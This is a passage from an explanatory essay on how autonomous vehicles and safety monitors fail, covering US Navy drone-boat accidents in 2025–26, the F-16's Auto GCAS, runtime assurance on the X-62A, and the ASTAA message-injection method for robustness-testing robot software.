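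Anduril's published reply, summarised by Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests with wider*, confirms that a software fault forced crews to tow several boats to shore and that testing resumed after a fix. The Journal's wording suggests that most or all of the 30 boats stopped, so "several" may be an understatement. Neither account explains which inputs the boats rejected or why. The sailors mentioned the configuration, which weakly suggests a wrong setting rather than a mistake in the program itself.

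The company also argued that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to surface. That is a fair defence of finding a fault in a test, but a weaker one of finding it with 30 boats and other traffic on the water, because two or three boats would probably have revealed the same fault. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, blamed the run of bad news on people who resent a company that disrupts their industry (Albergotti, 2025, *Anduril CEO*). But the harshest criticism of the May test came in an internal report from sailors, who do not compete with Anduril.

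### One fault, thirty stops

The designers seem to have intended the boats to idle. If a boat cannot interpret its commands, stopping is much better than acting on a guess, and it also makes the failure obvious. Each boat reached its safe state by the usual standard for one vehicle, but the number of boats that did so together caused the trouble.

Mechanical breakdowns tend to come one at a time, because a pump wears out sooner on one boat than on another. But thirty boats with the same program and settings will respond to the same unexpected command in the same way, within moments of each other. A spare boat does not help, because it runs the same program.

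Suppose each of 30 boats has a 2% chance of stopping on a given night. If the boats fail independently, an average of 0.6 will stop each night (30 × 0.02), and the chance of ten or more stopping is about one in five billion. Now suppose the only cause is a shared software fault that occurs on 2% of nights and stops every boat. The average is still 0.6 boats a night, and each boat's reliability record looks the same, but when the fault occurs, the Navy has to collect all 30 boats.

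Planners who look only at the average will provide too few towboats. Three towboats that each take an hour to bring in one drone can handle a single breakdown in an hour but need ten hours for thirty. In that time, a one-knot current would carry the last drones ten nautical miles (18.5 kilometres), perhaps into a shipping lane.

The simplest protection is to launch a few boats first and hold the rest until those few have accepted every type of command they will receive that night. Running a different program on each half of the fleet would limit a stop to half the boats, but the Navy would have to test twice as much software. A small separate controller could be added only to keep a stopped boat pointing into the waves and away from its neighbours. It would have to work without the main program, or it would stop too.

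A simulator could have exposed the hazard if a tester had sent the same bad command to all 30 simulated boats. The usual test oracle for a single boat checks whether the boat stopped when it should, and all 30 would pass. To catch the problem, the oracle would also have to count the stopped boats and measure how close they drifted to other traffic.

### The towing accident in June

On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for another test. The drones' engines were in neutral, and operators were supposed to leave the autonomy software off until the boats were well out to sea. The best public account is a passage in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026).

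The L3Harris software on one GARC came on anyway. In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object. The rule made sense in open water, but the boat could not keep that distance on a towrope that was presumably much shorter. The drone sped away, still attached, and swung from side to side in semicircles in front of the towboat, which capsized and threw the captain into the water. A boat driving away from another while roped to it would move in much this way, though Manson does not draw that connection.

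The captain could not take control of the drone. It turned back and came towards the capsized boat at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain drove his boat between the two, and a third boat pulled the man out, all in three minutes.

A spokesperson for the Navy's information warfare command said the vehicle had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The organization stopped the activity for a safety review and added procedures. It did not say, when asked, whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command, and it declined to confirm that the boat was a GARC.

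According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message disabling the lock that kept the drone out of autonomy mode. L3Harris replied that the operator was not its employee, which matters for blame but does not explain why one mistaken message was enough. Disabling the lock should not have started the engine, so something else must have switched the autonomy on, and no public account identifies it. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters in August 2025 that human error had combined with software failures, including a breakdown in communication between the boat's onboard systems and the external autonomy software. This account comes from one unnamed source, but if true, it would explain how the autonomy switched on after the mistaken message.

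As with Watchkeeper, the computer applied rules that were correct in one mode to a vehicle that was physically in another. The boat was in a safe state, with its engine in neutral, until a radio message took it out of that state. To fix this, the Navy added a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of the boat's current mode. If the display shows that the autonomy is on, a towboat captain has a chance to cut the rope.

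### The collision in July

There is good evidence for the collision itself. Reuters obtained videos, which two sources verified, and identified one boat as a GARC by its shape and the hull marking GARC-096. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a grey boat, apparently a Corsair, lying still. A black boat, apparently a GARC, approaches fast from the grey boat's starboard side, hits a wave, rides over its foredeck and seems to continue on course.

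The cause is much less certain. According to Reuters, the Corsair had stalled unexpectedly and officials were trying to fix a software glitch when the GARC hit it. The unnamed person who described the June accident blamed this one on a similar mix of software failure and human error. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. A GARC can steer itself or follow a remote operator, and no public account establishes which it was doing at the time.

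The accident was a cascade between vehicles. The Corsair's stop was harmless on its own, but it left the boat in a position that the GARC, or the person steering it, had not accounted for. Nothing had to pass between the boats' computers for the stop to cause damage.

The GARC first had to detect a low grey hull among waves early enough to avoid the collision. At 30 knots a boat covers about 15 metres a second. If it needs six seconds to recognise an obstacle, choose a new course and turn clear, it has to detect the obstacle from more than 90 metres away. The 80-metre rule from June would be too short at that speed.

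The GARC also had to detect that the Corsair had stopped. Collision-avoidance software predicts where nearby vessels are going, and in a planned exercise it may rely on their planned routes. Suppose the Corsair had been crossing the GARC's path at 20 knots, or about 10 metres a second, before it stalled. Ten seconds later, a prediction based on its old course would be wrong by about 100 metres, and the GARC could steer straight at the Corsair while its computer showed a safe gap there. The software would need a new measurement of the Corsair's position to correct the error.

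A radio message could provide the same information sooner, but a boat whose software has failed may be unable to report the failure. It is safer for every boat to send a short "under way" message each second, so that the others can treat a missing message as a warning. After three seconds without a message, the GARC would treat the Corsair as an obstacle that could be anywhere within 30 metres of its last reported position, and would widen that circle until its own sensors found the Corsair.

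The GARC then slowed down and steered wide instead of stopping. If every boat stops when a neighbour goes silent, one stall can stop the whole group and recreate the problem of the May exercise.

People knew the Corsair had stalled because they were working on it. They could have ordered every other boat to keep clear, or held the next run until someone had towed the Corsair away. The stall was a silent failure only for the GARC and whoever was directing it. If the videos show its movement correctly, the GARC kept going even after the violent jolt of the impact.

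### Drift, hold, return or hand over

Designers of an uncrewed boat have at least four safe states to choose from, and each works only if certain conditions hold.

| Safe state | Communications | Traffic | Enemy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with the engine idling | None needed to stop, but someone must learn where the boat is | Others can see it and steer around it | Friendly forces reach it first |
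| Hold position | None, but the boat needs a reliable position and working engine control | The chosen spot is clear and stays clear | No jamming or faking of satellite signals, and no one attacks a stationary boat |
| Return to a set point | None if the route is stored aboard | Collision avoidance still works, and the harbour has room | Nobody blocks the route or follows the boat home |
| Hand over to an operator | A working link with little delay, and an operator who is free | The operator can see enough to steer | Nobody jams or takes over the link |

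The three more active options depend on more equipment, often including the software that has just failed. In May the boats were rejecting their inputs, so an operator probably could not have steered them, and a program that cannot interpret a command may not be reliable enough to hold a position or return home. Drifting needs the least working equipment but relies the most on people nearby, so it suits a single boat in open water with a towboat close by.

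The choice of fallback state also depends on fleet size. Thirty boats that return together will converge on one harbour entrance, and thirty that hand over control together will need thirty operators, or some boats will have to wait. A sensible design would use several of these states in turn. A boat with a bad radio link could hold position for ten minutes, go to its own separate waiting area if the link did not recover, and drift only when its navigation was no longer reliable.

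Jamming can defeat the middle two options. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites a person who said the company had misunderstood how terrain and Russian jamming of satellite navigation could ruin the flight plans of Ghost, its small reconnaissance helicopter, in Ukraine. An enemy could also exploit an automatic stop. If one kind of bad input idles every boat, anyone who can produce that input can stop the whole fleet.

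### From tests to combat in 2026

The accidents disrupted the programme, though most of the details come from unnamed officials. Reuters reported that the Pentagon had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, and that the Navy's office for buying drone boats was under review after a series of setbacks. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. GAO had criticised unstable leadership and divided responsibilities in March 2025, before the accidents. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that later in 2025 the Navy put a single new executive in charge of buying robotic systems. Manson writes that rival companies began to share safety lessons.

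She adds that Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. But on 13 July 2026, US forces used three Corsairs to strike a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran (Barrett, 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). The GARC had its first live-fire training exercise the same month (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*).

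The Corsairs in the July attack carried explosives, which makes drifting a much worse safe state. If one had idled on the way to its target, it could have drifted into a fishing boat or been captured by Iran. Corsairs have also picked up American airmen from the sea near the Strait of Hormuz, and a boat carrying a survivor should drift only if serious attempts to return fail.

Stopped drones now risk being captured by an enemy. In September 2026, Iranian state television reported that the country's navy had captured an American underwater drone. US Central Command said the drone, an Anduril Dive-LD, had malfunctioned during a survey and was no longer in its possession. In early December, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hacked a Corsair and steered it onto a beach. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Claims to Have Captured a Saronic Corsair Sea Drone* (2026) calls this unlikely because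 the control link would be heavily encrypted, and suggests the boat either broke down and washed ashore or fell into Iranian hands at sea.

Such losses are easier to tolerate when the drone carries nothing secret. Central Command said the lost Dive-LD was an older model without classified equipment, and the military has long described the technology on its Saildrones, small surveillance boats, as commercially available. But commanders may still fight to keep a drone. *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats trying to steal* (Toropin, 2026) reports that American forces destroyed two boats whose crews had tried to take a Saildrone. Iranian state media described them as fishing boats and said several fishermen were missing.

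The Saildrone may have been working normally, but a drifting one would be easier to capture. This weakens Lewis's argument that an unmanned vehicle can wait because only the vehicle is at risk. The argument holds only if the owners are willing to lose the vehicle.

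## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

The safe state for a fighter jet about to hit the ground is a climb. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, known as Auto GCAS, takes control from the pilot for a few seconds, pulls up and gives control back. Auto GCAS uses a computer to catch the pilot's mistakes, whereas the Patriot batteries relied on people to catch the equipment's mistakes, a job that Hawley thought people do badly.

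*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity passed out, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned of the altitude and then told him to pull up, and his instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for him to recover, but he could not respond. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

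Pilots also fly working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or distracted. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to such crashes and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them.

### How the system finds the last safe moment

Auto GCAS needs no sensors beyond those already on the jet. Skoog, in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a 2009 briefing from the NASA manager of the test project, sets out the process, which repeats throughout the flight:

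1. The computer reads the jet's position, speed and attitude, and allows for its weight, load and available thrust.
2. It predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g and a climb.
3. It scans a stored elevation map of the ground ahead, sorts the points into bands by distance and keeps the highest point in each band. This reduces the landscape to a single profile.
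4. It adds margins for error and compares the predicted recovery with the profile.
5. If the two touch, the autopilot flies the recovery.
6. Once the jet is on course to clear the ground, the autopilot returns control to the pilot.

The computer checks whether a recovery started now would clear the ground, so Auto GCAS can wait to intervene until a recovery is almost too late. A jet diving at a target is on a collision course for many seconds before it is in danger, and a system that reacted to the jet's course alone would interrupt every such attack.

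Keeping only the highest point in each band allows for small errors in the jet's calculated position, because a nearby peak will probably still be in the profile. It also means the system may sometimes pull up for a peak the jet would have passed beside.

Engineers measure how late a recovery starts by the available reaction time, which is how many seconds the recovery could still be delayed before the aircraft would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable. The designers used the pilots' ratings to choose a limit of 1.5 seconds. If an automatic recovery starts with less time than that, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the recovery does not count as a nuisance.

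The student's jet was losing at least 900 feet a second, so 1.5 seconds corresponded to about 1,350 feet. In a gentle descent of 100 feet a second, a fixed height of 1,350 feet would trigger a recovery more than 13 seconds early, which is why Skoog prefers to measure in time rather than distance.

Test crews began with at least four seconds to spare and reduced the margin to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. By the time this testing ended in 2010, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command.

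### Why preventing collisions comes last

The system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the mission second, and preventing collisions third. Only three of the 20 requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list concern preventing collisions.

The order makes sense because collisions are rare. By 2016 the Air Force had fitted Auto GCAS to more than 600 F-16s. If each flew 200 hours a year for ten years, the fleet would have flown 1.2 million hours. The laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft, or roughly one for every 109,000 hours on these assumptions. A system that pulled up wrongly once every 1,000 hours would make more than 100 false recoveries for each real one. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

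A false recovery can also be fatal. If the navigation unit failed and reported the wrong attitude, the software could roll the jet upside down and "pull up" into the ground. The requirements therefore forbid an automatic recovery while any subsystem it depends on has failed. Separate monitors check for these failures, and the system becomes available again if the failure clears.

Each restriction gives up some protection:

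| Aim | Requirement | Who loses protection |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | No recovery after a failure in a supporting subsystem | A pilot who passes out while the navigation unit is broken |
| Do no harm | No recovery at very low speed | A pilot who is both slow and close to the ground |
| Do not interfere | No recovery during landing | A disoriented pilot on the approach |
| Do not interfere | The pilot can switch the system off or reduce its margins | A pilot who forgets to restore them |

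Withdrawing is a good safe state for Auto GCAS because the pilot is already flying the jet. A pilot who knows that the system has withdrawn is in the same position as every F-16 pilot before 2014. The system has to notify the pilot when the jet is too slow for a recovery and when a recovery starts and ends, and it shows indicators on the head-up display. Without a notice, a withdrawal would be a silent failure, and the more the pilot had come to rely on the system, the more dangerous it would be.

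The off switch resembles Watchkeeper's master override, which removed the drone's protection just when it was needed. Auto GCAS also has a "min" mode, which uses smaller margins for low-level flying. This mode gives pilots less reason to turn the system off entirely, but it leaves them the least margin when they are closest to the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted the system more because they could turn it off, so removing the switch might have reduced protection overall.

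### How many crashes it has prevented

The laboratory's count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots begins in September 2014. Counts can differ because someone has to judge whether the pilot would have recovered anyway, which was easy for an unconscious student but is harder in other cases. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credited the F-22's version of the software with three saves, in 2016, 2020 and 2021, while Lockheed Martin considered only the 2020 save definite.

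These figures count only successes. A success rate would also require the number of aircraft fitted with the system that hit the ground, and the reason it did not act in each case. The restrictions in the table are the obvious places to look for those reasons.

According to Air Force Magazine, Captain William Dubois became disoriented on a landing approach in the Middle East and died in the crash on 1 December 2014, when the Air Force had just begun fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s. Even if his aircraft had had the system, his survival might have depended on whether the software treated his approach as a landing.

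The Air Force extended Auto GCAS to the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy is due to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. The system would not have helped the F-35 in Alaska, which could not be controlled properly because its computer wrongly registered that it was on the ground.

### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks a system while it operates and overrides unsafe commands. The most common design is the Simplex architecture. The primary controller, which flies the aircraft, can be a person, a neural network or another complex program. When the monitor detects that the aircraft is approaching a safety limit, a switch hands control to a backup controller, which has a safe manoeuvre ready. In an F-16 with Auto GCAS, the pilot is the primary controller and the backup manoeuvre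 is the roll and pull-up.

This design lets engineers leave the most complicated part, the primary controller, unproven. They cannot check a neural network's response to every situation it might encounter, but they may be able to check a monitor that compares two curves and an autopilot that performs one manoeuvre. They can also replace the network without repeating those checks, because the monitor doesn't depend on how the primary controller works. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller, since a bad one would keep triggering the backup and never finish its task. A standard exists for using this design in uncrewed aircraft.

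The monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit, at the last point from which the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is within the limit, but no driver or computer can stop it in time.

Some designs do not need a proven backup controller. The backup proposes an escape path, and the monitor accepts the primary controller's next command only if a checked escape path would still exist afterwards. If the backup then fails to find a new path, the aircraft flies the last one that passed the check.

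Separate monitors can conflict with each other. Suppose an aircraft is about to hit a mountain and the only clear turn crosses a border it must not cross. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may cross the border. A single monitor that handled both limits could search for a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but it would cost more to build and be harder to check.

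According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most work on these monitors concerns the safety of the vehicle itself, such as avoiding collisions. This is the harder limitation for weapons, because speed and turning ability determine when an aircraft must pull up, but no comparable calculation determines whether a track is friendly. To block shots at friendly aircraft, a Patriot monitor would have needed its own way to identify them, and the Tornado was not answering identification queries.

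### Choosing the boundary

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is flying level at 200 metres a second straight towards the edge of a no-fly zone. The backup manoeuvre is a turn, which succeeds if the aircraft is flying parallel to the edge by the time it gets there. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the radius of a level turn as

R = V² / (g tan φ),

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and φ is the angle of bank. Let the monitor need half a second to detect the danger and switch, and let the aircraft need two seconds to roll into a bank of 60 degrees. The cautious assumption is that it flies straight for all 2.5 seconds. The monitor must then switch at a distance of

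200 × 2.5 + 200² / (9.81 × 1.732) = 500 + 2,354 = 2,854 metres.

| Speed (m/s) | Distance flown in 2.5 seconds (m) | Boundary with a 60° bank, 2 g (m) | Boundary with a 75° bank, 3.9 g (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 | 839 | 523 |
| 200 | 500 | 2,854 | 1,593 |
| 300 | 750 | 6,047 | 3,208 |

Doubling the speed from 100 to 200 metres a second more than triples the distance, because the turning radius grows with the square of the speed. A steeper bank allows a later switch but puts more load on the aircraft and anyone aboard.

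The result is reliable only if the inputs are accurate. If the speed reading is 200 when the true speed is 220, the aircraft needs 3,399 metres. The monitor would switch at 2,854 metres as designed, and the aircraft would enter the zone by as much as 545 metres. A 545-metre margin would cover that error, but it would also keep the primary controller out of airspace it could have used safely.

### The X-62A flights

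The X-62A, also called VISTA, is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test new flight software. An AI system can fly it. Ryan (2026) reports in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that the aircraft used infrared data to guide itself into position against a T-38 jet.

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a runtime monitor called Guardrails on the same aircraft, flown by a human pilot rather than a learned controller. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force.

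Guardrails does not switch abruptly as a Simplex system does. It blends the pilot's command with that of a backup turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here *h* is the margin by which the predicted backup manoeuvre would stay within the limits, and β sets how sharply the monitor intervenes. λ rises from near zero far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, to one at the limit, where the backup has full control. If λ is 0.5 at a certain margin, it is 0.25 at twice that margin and 0.125 at three times.

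In one test, the monitor kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly past both limits. In another, it banked the jet to about 75 degrees to fly along the edge of a forbidden area, and the pilot could not force the jet across.

Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 scenarios, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The monitor limited the command correctly, but the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model predicted. An oracle that checked only the commands would have missed the excess g-force. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude floor as control shifted between pilot and monitor. The mathematical guarantee applies to the simplified model, which treats the jet as a point and ignores wind.

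A pilot trying to exceed the limits is a demanding test, and the monitor handles commands the same way whether they come from a person or a neural network. But a network could change its commands many times a second, which might make the bobbing worse, and it could reach combinations of speed and attitude that no test pilot tried. The 2024 flights are good evidence that the method works on a fast jet, but weaker evidence that it can keep a learned controller within the limits.

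### When the monitor is wrong

The main objection to runtime assurance is that the monitor relies on sensors too. Auto GCAS depends on the jet's navigation system and a stored terrain map, and Skoog lists both among the sources of error the test flights were meant to measure. The map cannot show a mast built after the survey, and if the navigation system gives the wrong position, the computer compares the jet's path with the wrong terrain.

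The danger is greatest when the primary controller and the monitor rely on the same bad reading, a common-cause failure like the one in the F-35's frozen struts. A human pilot in clear weather can look out of the window, but an AI pilot may steer by the same position data that the monitor uses.

Independent sensors are the strongest protection against a false position. A radar altimeter measures height above the ground directly, so it can reveal the error when its reading doesn't match the terrain map. But altimeters can also be wrong, as Watchkeeper's laser altimeters were in cloud, and a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which is right. If a pilot is aboard, the monitor can disengage and leave the decision to the pilot. On an uncrewed aircraft with an unproven controller, disengaging the monitor removes the only trusted part of the system, so the designer needs another safe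 state, perhaps a climb above every peak in the area.

Integrity checks require fewer resources. Hobbs and colleagues describe software that detects when a component stops sending its regular "heartbeat" signal, and reasonableness checks that reject values outside a plausible range. Auto GCAS also has hardware and software tests to reduce the risk that one broken part will cause a wrong recovery. These checks suit parts that fail obviously. A height reading that is wrong by 300 metres but arrives on time and changes smoothly would pass both a heartbeat check and a simple range check.

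To find out which errors get through, engineers can inject faults into the monitor itself:

| Injected fault | Check that should catch it | Correct response with a pilot aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Position messages stop | Heartbeat | Withdraw and notify the pilot |
| Position freezes but messages continue | Comparison with speed | Withdraw and notify the pilot |
| Height is 300 metres too great | Comparison with a radar altimeter | Withdraw and notify the pilot |
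| Attitude is upside down | Comparison with a second attitude sensor | Withdraw, and never roll towards the ground |
| One hill is missing from the map | Radar altimeter, if it detects the hill in time | Warn the pilot, since the planned recovery may be too late |

The tester should run each fault twice, once in safe flight and once in a dive. In safe flight, an inactive monitor looks correct whether it has disengaged properly or failed without detecting the fault. The dive shows whether the monitor still protects the aircraft. If it has disengaged, the tester can check the pilot's display for a warning.

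## Injecting bad messages into robot software: the ASTAA test programme

An engineer who injects faults by hand tries only the faults they think of, and a robot's components may exchange hundreds of different values. Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA) is a tool that generates bad values automatically. It alters the messages between components while the robot is running and checks for crashes and broken safety rules. Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) developed it with money from the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center. At the time, according to NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, standard tests of unmanned systems mainly covered physical qualities such as mobility, endurance and operating temperature.

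*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of five years of tests on 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms, and uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. It was the founding field study of injecting bad messages into robot software, a method engineers still use. Most of the robots were prototypes from the 2010s, so the bug counts are a poor guide to machines in service today.

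### Ballista and the CRASH scale

ASTAA grew out of Ballista, a Carnegie Mellon project of the 1990s for testing operating systems. A program gets a service from an operating system by calling a function and passing it values, such as a file and the number of bytes to read. Ballista passed unsuitable values on purpose and recorded the result.

The testers organised the bad values by data type instead of by function. For whole numbers, their dictionary held 0, 1, −1, the largest number the computer can store, and powers of two and their neighbours. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998), in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, tested 233 functions with only 190 values. Their only requirement of each function was that it "doesn't crash, doesn't hang", so nobody had to write down what each one should do. Across ten operating systems, between 42% and 63% of the functions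 failed at least one test.

The dictionary had to include ordinary values too. Some functions return immediately if the requested length is zero, so they never touch an invalid memory address passed in the same call. To expose a function that mishandles the bad address, the tester has to combine that address with a normal length.

Koopman, Sung and colleagues, in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, had already defined a scale for the results in 1997:

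| Letter | Category | Result of the bad input |
|---|---|---|
| C | Catastrophic | The whole system, or more than one program, crashes or hangs |
| R | Restart | One program hangs until someone restarts it |
| A | Abort | One program ends abnormally |
| S | Silent | The system reports no error when it should |
| H | Hindering | The system reports the wrong error |

A call that opens a file with no name and reports success is a Silent failure. The scale ranks failures from worst to mildest for an office computer, but Koopman and colleagues noted that the order changes for fault-tolerant systems, whose designers assume that a failed part stops quickly and visibly. Of the five operating systems they tested, only FTX, made for high-availability computers, never hung, but it had more Silent failures than QNX, which aborted often.

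Silent failures are also the hardest to count. The 1997 tests covered a handful of functions, and the testers found Silent failures by looking for calls that reported success when they should have reported an error. Ballista covered far more functions but left out Silent failures, because the testers saw no way to find them without detailed information about every function. In *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, Koopman and DeVale (2000) estimated that on 15 operating systems, between 6% and 19% of tests with bad inputs produced no sign of an error. Another 18% to 33% ended in an abnormal termination, which a user would notice.

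### How ASTAA tests a robot

Operating-system functions mostly do one job and return. A robot builds up a map, follows a plan in a fixed order and reacts to its own movements, and its components work by sending one another messages. ASTAA therefore tests whole runs of the robot instead of single calls:

1. Engineers describe the robot. They list its message types, its start-up and shutdown sequences, and its safety invariants, such as "the robot does not move while the emergency stop is engaged". Most of this comes from the robot's documentation.
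2. ASTAA generates test cases. Each is a list of rules, for example "in all wheel-speed messages between second 12 and second 15, set the forward speed to −1". The bad values come from a dictionary like Ballista's, and the times are random.
3. ASTAA runs the robot or a simulation of it, with the tool placed between the components. It changes the chosen fields and forwards everything else untouched. The testers call this interception.
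4. Monitors look for crashed or unresponsive programs and compare the messages with the safety invariants, either during the run or afterwards from a log.
5. If the run fails, ASTAA tries to reduce it to the few messages and fields that caused the failure.

The last step uses a technique called delta debugging. Suppose a failing run contains 1,000 messages and only one triggers the failure. The tool replays half of them. If the failure recurs, it discards the other half, and if not, it tries that half instead. About ten rounds are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. When a failure needs several messages, the tool removes fewer messages at a time and takes more rounds. It then varies the fields of the remaining messages to find which values trigger the failure. If a system cannot replay a log, none of this works, and the developers get only the record of the failed run.

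The testers usually left timestamps and sequence numbers alone, because bad values there tended to make a component reject the whole message, which hid more serious faults deeper in the component. This meant the tests could miss timing errors, which can be serious in themselves, as the Patriot's clock error was at Dhahran. Hutchison and colleagues cite a Mars lander that was lost, at a cost of $350 million, probably because its software did not allow for timing differences between sensors. Like Watchkeeper, it registered a landing while still in the air, in this case several kilometres up.

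### Why altering live messages works better than inventing them

A robot's sensor readings depend on its own actions. When the software commands more speed, the next speed reading should rise, and the software uses that reading to choose its next command. If a tester replaces the readings with invented ones, this feedback loop breaks, and the robot may fail only because the readings no longer respond to its commands. Intercepting messages lets the tester corrupt one reading and leave the rest of the loop working, which shows whether the robot can recover from a single bad value.

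Many faults also appear only when the robot is in a particular state. One vehicle obeyed its speed limit when driving forwards but not in reverse, because its software compared the limit with a negative number. An invented message sent to a parked vehicle would not have revealed this. Of the 133 bugs that the researchers could classify, 74 needed ordinary messages as well as the bad one to trigger them. For 36 of these, the ordinary messages had to come first, to put the robot in the right state. For 14, they had to come afterwards, so that the bad value could pass through the software, and 24 needed ordinary messages both before and after.

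The third advantage lies in the contents of a message. Some bugs appeared only if 10 to 14 fields met certain conditions. An example with invented numbers shows what that means for a tester. Suppose a bug needs ordinary values in 13 fields and one particular bad value in a fourteenth. A made-up value suits each of the 13 fields half the time, and the dictionary holds ten bad values. An invented message then triggers the bug with probability

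(1/2)¹³ × 1/10 = 1/81,920.

A live message already has suitable values in the 13 fields. If the tester alters one field at random, the probability is 1/14 × 1/10 = 1/140, or nearly 600 times as high.

Interception takes more work to set up, because the tester has to reroute traffic that normally travels on a shared network. Where this was impractical, the team inserted extra messages among the live ones, or altered a recorded log and replayed it to a single component. Replay is safe for a component such as a route planner, whose output does not affect its own later input. More than half of the bugs came from tests of separate components, not from live interception on a whole robot.

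### What the tests found

The published analysis covers more than 150 bugs from 11 projects. The owners of the other systems did not allow the team to disclose results, even in combined totals.

About 69% of the bugs, 100 in all, showed up as crashes or hangs. That figure depends on what the testers could check, so it is weak evidence that most robot failures are obvious. Many of the systems had no safety specification, and in those the testers could recognise almost no failures other than crashes and hangs. In one system that did have a specification, 64% of the bugs violated it without causing a crash or hang.

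As a rough estimate, if crashes and hangs made up 36% of the bugs in every system, as they did in that one, the 100 crashes and hangs that the team found would imply about 278 bugs in total (100/0.36). About 178 of them would involve no crash or hang, compared with the 45 or so in the data. One system is a poor basis for such an estimate, and a broken safety rule is not always a silent failure, since the robot may have logged a warning. But the data clearly undercount bugs that cause no crash or hang, because testers without a specification miss silent failures.

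A 2021 follow-up by Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, supports this. It reports on an unmanned ground vehicle, the only system they had tested that came with a concrete safety specification. Without invariant checks, the testers would have missed 22 of its 27 bugs (81%). The vehicle may be the same system as in the 2018 paper, with the bugs counted differently. On four open-source robots, for which the testers took rules from public documentation, they would have missed 9 of 34 (26%). Both the software and the thinner set of rules may explain part of that gap.

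A single bad message was enough to trigger most of the bugs. For 42% of them, the message needed only one bad value in one field, and another 22% needed several bad fields. Only 8% needed repeated bad data. About 5% appeared with no injected value, usually because of a configuration mistake. A robot can easily receive a single corrupted message in normal use, so these faults were more plausible than developers sometimes thought. In one case, ASTAA testing showed that a bad input could drive a robotic arm into the robot's own base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible, but a few weeks later they triggered the fault by accident, and the arm badly damaged an expensive tool on its end.

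Hutchison and colleagues did not run ordinary tests on the same systems for comparison, so they cannot show how many of the bugs such tests would have missed. Three of the authors classified the bugs by hand from reports that varied in detail, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the tool and most of the systems are closed. We can't calculate a failure rate from the bug counts because nobody published the number of test runs. The results are good evidence that the method finds real faults, many of which the developers confirmed, but much weaker evidence that it finds more than other methods would.

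### The speed limit that never applied

The format that computers use for decimal numbers includes a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which a computer produces when a calculation has no answer. For example, software may calculate speed by dividing the distance between two positions by the time between them. If the same position message arrives twice, the software divides zero metres by zero seconds and gets NaN.

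If a program asks whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to any number, the answer is always "false". One of the robots that ASTAA tested had a speed check that worked roughly like this:

```
if speed > limit:
    slow down
```

If the limit is 2 metres a second and the speed is 3, the condition is true and the robot slows down. A speed of NaN makes the condition false, so the robot never slows down, and in the test it kept accelerating.

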